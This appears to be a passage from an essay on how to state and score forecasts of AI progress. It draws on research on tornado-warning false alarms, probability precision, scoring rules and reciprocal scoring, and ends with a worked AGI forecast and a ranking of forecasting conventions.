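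Even investors who are certain of a forecast have the same problem. Branwen imagines someone who knew in 2000 that the founder of the most successful social network would be worth at least $10 billion in 2010. That person couldn't have bought shares in social networking as a whole, and Facebook grew fastest while it was a private company. He also quotes the writer Morgan Housel, who counted 272 American car companies in 1909. Three became the industry's leaders, and two of those later went bankrupt.

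The argument is convincing for people who have to bet heavily on one company at one moment, but much weaker for people who can prepare at low cost. If preparing costs 0.2 units a year, the port can start today and come out ahead if the ships arrive at any time in the next fifty years, so its managers need to know only the direction and a very rough limit on how long the ships will take. If there is only an even chance that the ships will ever come, that limit falls to about 25 years. The court that read Vera's forecast and refused a thirty-year contract for stenographers was in a similar position. It lost little by refusing, and the decision was right whether the software came in 2000 or 2010.

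Branwen accepts part of this reply. He thinks forecasts without exact dates are useful to society as a whole, which can be early many times and keep trying. An investment fund could retry a promising idea at growing intervals, such as after 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 years. The fund would then limit its losses if the idea is bad and eventually succeed if it is good. A research agency can use a trend such as Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, to estimate timing within a decade or so and work on whatever is lagging behind.

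### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

In the table, the port that gave up after two quiet years did worst. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) ask whether the villagers in Aesop's fable were right to stop coming after two or three false alarms. Answering a call costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10. A wolf attack costs $600, for three sheep at $200 each. The cost-loss ratio is 0.1, so the boy should have called whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was above 10%, even if up to 90% of his calls were false alarms.

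Roulston and Smith then suppose that people respond less when forecasters warn at lower probabilities. In their simplest version, all probabilities are equally common, and the share of people who act equals the probability at which warnings go out, so only one person in ten would act on warnings issued at 10%. If protection costs very little, the best threshold is about 58%. The UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. But a forecaster who stays silent at 40% to protect her credibility withholds information that many users would want to act on. Roulston and Smith prefer forecasters to publish the probability and let users decide.

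Evidence from real warnings is mixed. According to the US National Weather Service, forecasters who warn about every small storm miss few tornadoes and give people more time, but raise many false alarms. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. They didn't observe whether people ignored the warnings.

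Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done after a recent tornado warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Nearly two-thirds of respondents thought false alarms were very rare in their area, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. Their beliefs about how common false alarms were did not predict what they did.

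Other surveys have had conflicting results. Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether they acted. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. However, a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, found that people who thought flood warnings were often wrong were less likely to evacuate.

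False alarms probably reduce trust in forecasters somewhat, but much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. The reason for the warning also seems to matter. Over a third of the people Trainor and colleagues surveyed defined a false alarm as a warning issued without good cause, while others thought a reasonable alarm could still turn out false. According to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), agencies can reduce scepticism by being open.

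A warning that is right but too early may seem like a false alarm. Simmons and Sutter found that tornado warnings given up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, but that earlier warnings were associated with more deaths than no warning at all, possibly because people decided the alarm was false when no tornado came soon.

These findings may not carry over to AI forecasts. People in tornado country get many warnings and learn within the hour whether each was right, but readers of twenty-year forecasts get very little practice at judging them. Readers may also blame the whole field for one forecaster's missed date.

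### Warnings that change the outcome

In June 2026 hundreds of people in Wellington evacuated before a forecast swell. The damage was limited, and journalists and social media users asked whether officials had overreacted. In *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings*, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) reply that the swell was extreme, with one wave of about 10 metres. They add that sound precautions can look like overreaction when damage is avoided or the hazard is milder than forecast. They recommend public reviews after each event to explain what officials knew and why they acted.

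An evacuation doesn't change the waves, so anyone can still check the forecast of the swell. Grading is harder when people act on a warning and prevent the event. Suppose an engineer says a dam has a 60% chance of failing within five years, or 5% if the owner lowers the water. The owner lowers it, and the dam is still standing five years later. Grading the 60% would give the engineer a poor Brier score of 0.36, but the 5% forecast is the one that applied, and it scores 0.0025. To test the 60%, a grader would have to look at similar dams whose owners didn't lower the water.

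Forecasts can also make an event come sooner. Benjamin Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about recent AI progress, but a chief executive who predicts what their own company will do is partly announcing a plan. Investors who believe a forecast of fast progress may pay for the computers that make it come true. A forecaster who gets the date right by helping to cause the event has shown influence rather than foresight.

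A warning that leads to a delay is the hardest case, because the event comes after the forecast date, just as it would if the forecaster had been wrong. If *AI 2027* persuaded governments to slow AI research, its pace multiplier would fall as though its authors had misjudged the technology. (By the group's own November estimate, AI research is ahead of the scenario, so there is no delay to explain yet.)

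A grader should score a forecast's date and its benefit separately. Suppose a warning leads regulators to delay crewless ships by five years, and an unprepared port needs three of those years to get ready. The port pays 3 units instead of losing 10, so the warning saves it 7 units. The grader should credit the forecast with those 7 units, minus whatever the delay costs everyone else, even though the published date was five years too early.

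A forecaster who says her warning delayed the event has to show that it did. This is easiest if she said beforehand what would slow the event and by roughly how much, and people then did it before the forecast date. It also helps if the event came on time in places where nobody acted. Without such evidence, her claim is as hard to disprove as the excuses Philip Tetlock heard from political experts, and a grader should treat the forecast as too early.

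## Which scoring conventions would most improve AI forecasting?

AI forecasting would probably improve most if forecasters wrote down in advance exactly what would count as the event. The next most helpful convention is giving probabilities over a range of dates, followed by publishing every forecast instead of a selection. Better scoring rules also help, but a grader can apply them only to clearly stated forecasts. The experiments on these conventions mostly used questions that resolved within weeks or months, so applying the results to forecasts for 2035 or 2050 needs some justification.

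### What would count as the event?

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes an attempt to measure the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. The attempt taught the researcher little, partly because it was unclear whether many of the old forecasts had come true. A forecast from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a program that could only pass IQ tests would count.

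A precisely worded forecast can still be hard to score. When researchers checked a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which covered only people aged 15 and over.

A good resolution criterion therefore specifies the event, the source, and what happens if the source changes or disappears. AI Digest's survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, and the median respondent gave a 40% chance. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI removed the category in April, so nobody could score the answers. Epoch AI also raised the year's result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its analysis. The median forecast of 60% was six points too low on the old figure and nearly thirteen on the new one.

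Benchmarks make this problem worse because their makers keep revising them. Many forecasts also assume that AI's abilities rise with the computing power used to train it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven of them had both a public estimate of training computing power and a time horizon from METR. Estimates of computing power were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026.

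Costa also compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon on the seven systems that had results on both. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to a horizon about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Suppose the best system's horizon is one hour on both versions and doubles every seven months on the old one. It would take four doublings, or 28 months, to reach sixteen hours. On the new version the horizon would double every 5.8 months, so the same AI progress would reach sixteen hours in about 23 months, five months sooner. Because the comparison covers only seven systems, the gap could be anywhere from less than a month to about eight months.

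METR produced 52 of the 71 measurements that Costa counted. He does not blame METR for this, and says its openness made the audit possible. But if one organisation changes its test, the meaning of many forecasts changes at once.

Costa wants forecasters to state the benchmark's version, the exact model, the tools and computing budget it may use, and how to convert scores if the version changes. Good conversions need more data than anyone has collected. He calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. His sample is a selection of AI systems, so the percentages describe only his record.

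The main drawback of written criteria is that the event people can define is often narrower than the one they care about. People can also exploit written criteria. OpenAI sets its own risk ratings, so it could have changed the answers to AI Digest's questions by rating its models more or less cautiously. Forecasters can choose a criterion that is easy to meet and then publicly describe it as something grander. The case for written criteria is based on the many forecasts nobody could grade, not on an experiment.

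### Probabilities instead of one date

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he found encouraging. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, tells this story before measuring how much such vagueness reduces accuracy. It uses 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world events, collected by the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency between 2011 and 2015.

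The researchers rounded each probability to the middle of its category, as if the forecaster had chosen from a short list of phrases. The table gives the average percentage by which this rounding worsened the Brier scores.

| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
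| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

The superforecasters' average losses from rounding look very large partly because their scores were so good that a little rounding could worsen them by a large percentage. Their median losses were 10%, 55% and 142%. Most of the loss came from rounding very high and very low probabilities. When forecasts were rounded into seven categories, superforecasters' scores got 86% worse in the top and bottom categories and about 2% worse near 50%.

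Those extremes matter in AI forecasting. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave it 8.6%. Both forecasts fall in the lowest of the seven categories, so rounding would have hidden that the experts thought it almost four times as likely.

A single date is even cruder than two categories, because it gives no probability. But applying Friedman and colleagues' findings about probabilities to dates is an inference. They rounded existing forecasts and did not randomly assign people to use words or numbers, and forecasters answered an average of 76 days before the questions closed. Their work doesn't show that anyone can usefully distinguish a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 from a 45% chance.

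People also find it hard to give honest ranges. Carlini found that the narrow 90% ranges his readers gave on programming contests were typical of all 30 of his questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. At least a few readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, and OpenAI had reached the top of that range by October 2025. Another reader's range, $2 billion to $20 trillion, is very likely to be right but almost useless, so a scoring rule for ranges has to penalise width as well as misses. Carlini analysed the answers before anyone knew the outcomes, and some readers may have answered casually because there was no prize.

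Training helps with overconfidence. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to receive about 45 minutes of training or none, and to work alone or in teams. One kind of training covered how to start from the rate of similar events, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life. These scores run from 0 to 2 because the researchers added up the errors for every possible answer.

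| Condition | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Team, no training | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Team, probability training | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Training improved scores by about a tenth, and working in a team improved them more. Forecasters also got feedback from a leaderboard that showed their own score and those of the best tenth of their group. Everyone had a leaderboard, so we can't tell from the trial how much the feedback helped.

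A forecaster who gives a probability distribution over dates doesn't need a separate tolerance. One who insists on a single date can add a margin in a few words, as in "2030, and I'm 80% sure it's within two years." Because a forecaster could declare a margin so wide that nothing counts as a miss, the grader should score this as a range forecast, with a penalty for width, instead of using the kind of window the flu contest used.

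### What does a score add?

Scoring people makes them more accurate, at least over a few weeks. For *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues recruited 1,284 people online in early June 2021 and asked them to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They promised $100 to each of the five most accurate forecasters in one group, and the same prizes by lottery to a control group. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the scored group and −0.34 for the control group. The scored group also spent slightly longer on the survey.

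Readers can learn little from a CRPS of four years unless they know what a simple rule would have scored. Subtracting the score of such a reference forecast from the forecaster's score makes the comparison and keeps the incentive to be honest, because nothing the forecaster reports can change the reference's score. Dividing by the reference's score can destroy that incentive. Suppose the reference gives an event a 10% chance and a forecaster believes it is 50% likely. The reference's Brier score is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes any error count 81 times as much if the event doesn't happen. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting 1 in 82, or about 1%. Dividing once, after adding up the scores on many questions, greatly reduces the problem.

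Whoever chooses the reference forecast can choose a weak one. Naming two in advance, such as a trend line and a rival group's median forecast, makes this harder.

A grader must also decide which version of a forecast to score, since forecasters revise. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that tournaments often average a forecaster's Brier scores only over the days after the first forecast, so people gain by waiting until the answer is clearer. They propose scores that adjust for when forecasts are made and give more weight to late errors, because forecasting is easier then. Using 414,168 scores from a four-year geopolitical tournament, they found that training and teams may not improve foresight as they define it. This weakens the Good Judgment Project's result, though the paper's definition of foresight is open to question. A government that needs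 years to prepare cares most about early accuracy, to which their rule gives the least weight. For AI forecasts, a simple remedy is to score whatever forecast stands on 1 January each year.

The convention of separate results for whether, when and by what route costs almost nothing once forecasters give probabilities. The log score divides exactly into these parts:

ln P(event, date and route) = ln P(event) + ln P(date, given the event) + ln P(route, given the event and date)

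The invented optimist about computer chess gave a 98% chance of a win by 1997 but only 3% to the decade when it came, and a 20% chance that any win would come from fast calculation. His score of −5.12 is the sum of −0.02 for whether, −3.49 for when and −1.61 for the route, so almost all his error was in the timing and the route. The forecaster called uncertain scored −0.60, −1.30 and −0.69, a total of −2.59. Because the optimist could still report only his "whether" score, which is the best of anyone's, a grader should always print the three parts with their total.

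### Questions that won't resolve for decades

A forecast for 2045 cannot be scored for nearly twenty years unless the forecaster also gives earlier dated milestones. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that would undermine the case for long timelines: AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI doing more than half of AI research. Milestones have to be events that rival forecasters disagree about, because otherwise reaching them would not favour any forecaster over another.

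Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so a milestone for 2031 probably can't rely on a test that exists today. Nobody knows yet how well accuracy on short-term questions predicts accuracy on long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn more when the 2030 questions from its 2022 tournament resolve.

Reciprocal scoring is a way to score a forecast without waiting for the event. The organiser divides good forecasters into two groups and pays each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. Karger and colleagues tested this in the same experiment by promising a third group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. That group's median error was −0.52, almost the same as the −0.53 of the group scored on real outcomes. When the researchers scored the whole range of each forecast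 instead of its midpoint, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the outcome-scored group (−0.51 against −0.61) but still much better than the control group (−0.32). *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post about identifying skilled forecasters, says such methods evaluate people almost as well as scoring them against events.

The method depends on the forecasters expecting each other to work hard. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if they agree. They could all say zero without doing any research and collect the money. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the work, the others have to do it too to match that forecast.

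The researchers also note that people may hold back something they know because the other group probably doesn't know it, copy what they think are the other group's biases, or collude with a friend in the other group. Large anonymous teams help with some of these problems. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

Shared error is a bigger problem for AI. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 had privately believed that AI had a 30% chance of winning gold at the Olympiad by 2025. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded her for reporting something near the group's 2.3%, and nobody would have found out that her own forecast was more accurate. Recruiting people with good records doesn't solve this, because the group's members already had good records. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential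 Risk* that the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. For AI, reciprocal scoring seems more useful for getting people to work hard on a question than for deciding who is right.

### All the forecasts, graded by someone else

A complete list of a forecaster's predictions stops them from remembering only their successes. Online platforms keep such lists automatically, but a company leader who makes forecasts in interviews does not. A forecaster can still make the list misleading by adding easy questions or splitting one prediction into several.

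Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project chose which questions to answer, so they could have raised their scores by picking easy ones. To correct for this, Mellers and colleagues compared each person's score on a question with other people's scores on the same question, and measured the difference in standard deviations. Someone who answered only easy questions gained nothing, since everyone else did well on them too. This works only if many people answer each question, which is rare for AI forecasts beyond a year or two.

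Asking rival forecasters the same questions also lets a grader compare them fairly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and subject experts answered the same questions. Had each group instead picked its own best predictions, both could have claimed victory. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as "level-playing-field competitions" that can compare individuals, teams and computer programs.

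Independent grading matters most where the criterion leaves room for judgment. But independent graders can disagree. Stuart Armstrong's two groups of volunteers differed by 12 points when grading Kurzweil's predictions. Independent graders also cost money, and a forecaster who chooses and pays the grader can influence the result.

### One forecast, rewritten

Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. The example below uses invented probabilities to show how someone with roughly that view might state it on 1 January 2027.

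1. **Event.** An AI system does at least as well as a professional on more than half of 300 projects. The projects are ones that people do on a computer and that take a professional between a day and a month. The grader picks them at random from all occupations, in proportion to total wages, and the judges don't know who did the work.
2. **Resolution.** A named institute that takes no money from AI companies runs the test every December until 2035, under rules it publishes now. If it closes, a named substitute takes over.
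3. **Dates.** The chance that a system has passed is 15% by the end of 2027, 40% by 2028, 60% by 2029, 70% by 2030, 75% by 2031, 78% by 2032, 81% by 2033, 83% by 2034 and 85% by 2035. That leaves 15% for later or never.
4. **Route.** If a system passes by 2035, there is an 80% chance that the first to do so is mainly a large language model.
5. **Milestone.** There is a 70% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI system will complete half of a published set of three-week software projects without help. If it does, the figure for 2029 rises to 69%. If not, it falls to 40%.
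6. **Reference.** The rival forecast is a steady 3.4% chance each year, which gives a median of 2047, the same as AI researchers gave in 2023.
7. **Record.** The forecaster publishes a list of all earlier dated forecasts about AI and a revised forecast every January. The institute scores every version, and the reference, by the same rule.

The probabilities in the milestone must be consistent with the forecast for 2029. For example, a 70% chance of moving to 69% and a 30% chance of moving to 40% average to about 60%, so the current forecast should be about 60%. This check prevents forecasters from predicting that they will become more confident whatever happens.

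The institute applies the ranked probability score to the nine year-ends. Anyone can work out in advance what each outcome would mean.

| When a system passes | Forecaster's score (lower is better) | Reference's score |
|---|---|---|
| During 2029 | 0.63 | 4.67 |
| During 2032 | 1.73 | 2.44 |
| During 2033 | 2.29 | 1.82 |
| Not by the end of 2035 | 4.27 | 0.27 |

The forecaster's median is mid-2029, and she beats the reference if a system passes by the end of 2032. Her own probabilities therefore set her tolerance at about three and a half years, and she can't extend it later.

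The rewritten forecast has drawbacks. If the average project takes a week, the professionals' versions alone would take about six years of work for each new set of projects. The route may be impossible to check if the company that builds the system doesn't explain how it did so. The event covers only work on a computer. A company leader who thinks AGI should also be able to repair a boiler or nurse a patient needs another question, probably with later dates. The forecast of "one to four years" didn't specify whether physical work counted, so two people who agreed on it might have meant events ten years apart.

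### A ranking

The table ranks the eight conventions by how much they would probably improve AI forecasting, with some allowance for difficulty.

| Convention | Expected gain | Difficulty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written resolution criteria | Very large | Low for test scores, high for AGI | Argument, from forecasts nobody could grade |
| 2. Date distributions | Large | Low, though people need practice | Rounding of 888,328 short-range forecasts; a randomised trial of training |
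| 3. Complete lists | Large | Low on platforms, high for public figures | Argument |
| 4. Proper score against a reference | Moderate | Low once criteria and probabilities exist | Proof that honesty pays; an experiment over a few weeks |
| 5. Dated milestones | Moderate, perhaps very large | Moderate | Argument, with a partial test due in 2030 |
| 6. Independent graders, same rule for rivals | Moderate | High | Argument |
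| 7. Separate results for whether, when and route | Small | Low | Argument |
| 8. Tolerances declared in advance | Small if there are probabilities | Low | Argument |

Written criteria come first because the other conventions depend on them. A date distribution for an undefined event can't be scored, and an independent grader of a vague forecast mostly reports a personal opinion. Graders and tolerances rank low because clear criteria and probabilities make them mostly unnecessary. Both would rank much higher for existing forecasts made without criteria or probabilities.

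A ranking based only on randomised experiments would instead put scoring first, because telling people they would be scored improved their accuracy, and it would add training and teams, which aren't on the list. That ranking makes sense for questions about next month but is less convincing for AGI, where the usual difficulty is that forecasters haven't said what they mean, and nobody can reward accuracy until they do.

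The case for putting milestones first is stronger. Governments and companies will make their most important decisions about AI before most long-range forecasts resolve, and even a perfectly stated distribution for 2040 gives them no evidence about whom to believe in 2028. Milestones are the only convention listed here that could provide that evidence. They rank fifth because it is unclear whether people who forecast well on near-term questions also do well on distant ones. If the 2030 results show that they do, milestones should move up to second, behind only the criteria that each milestone needs.
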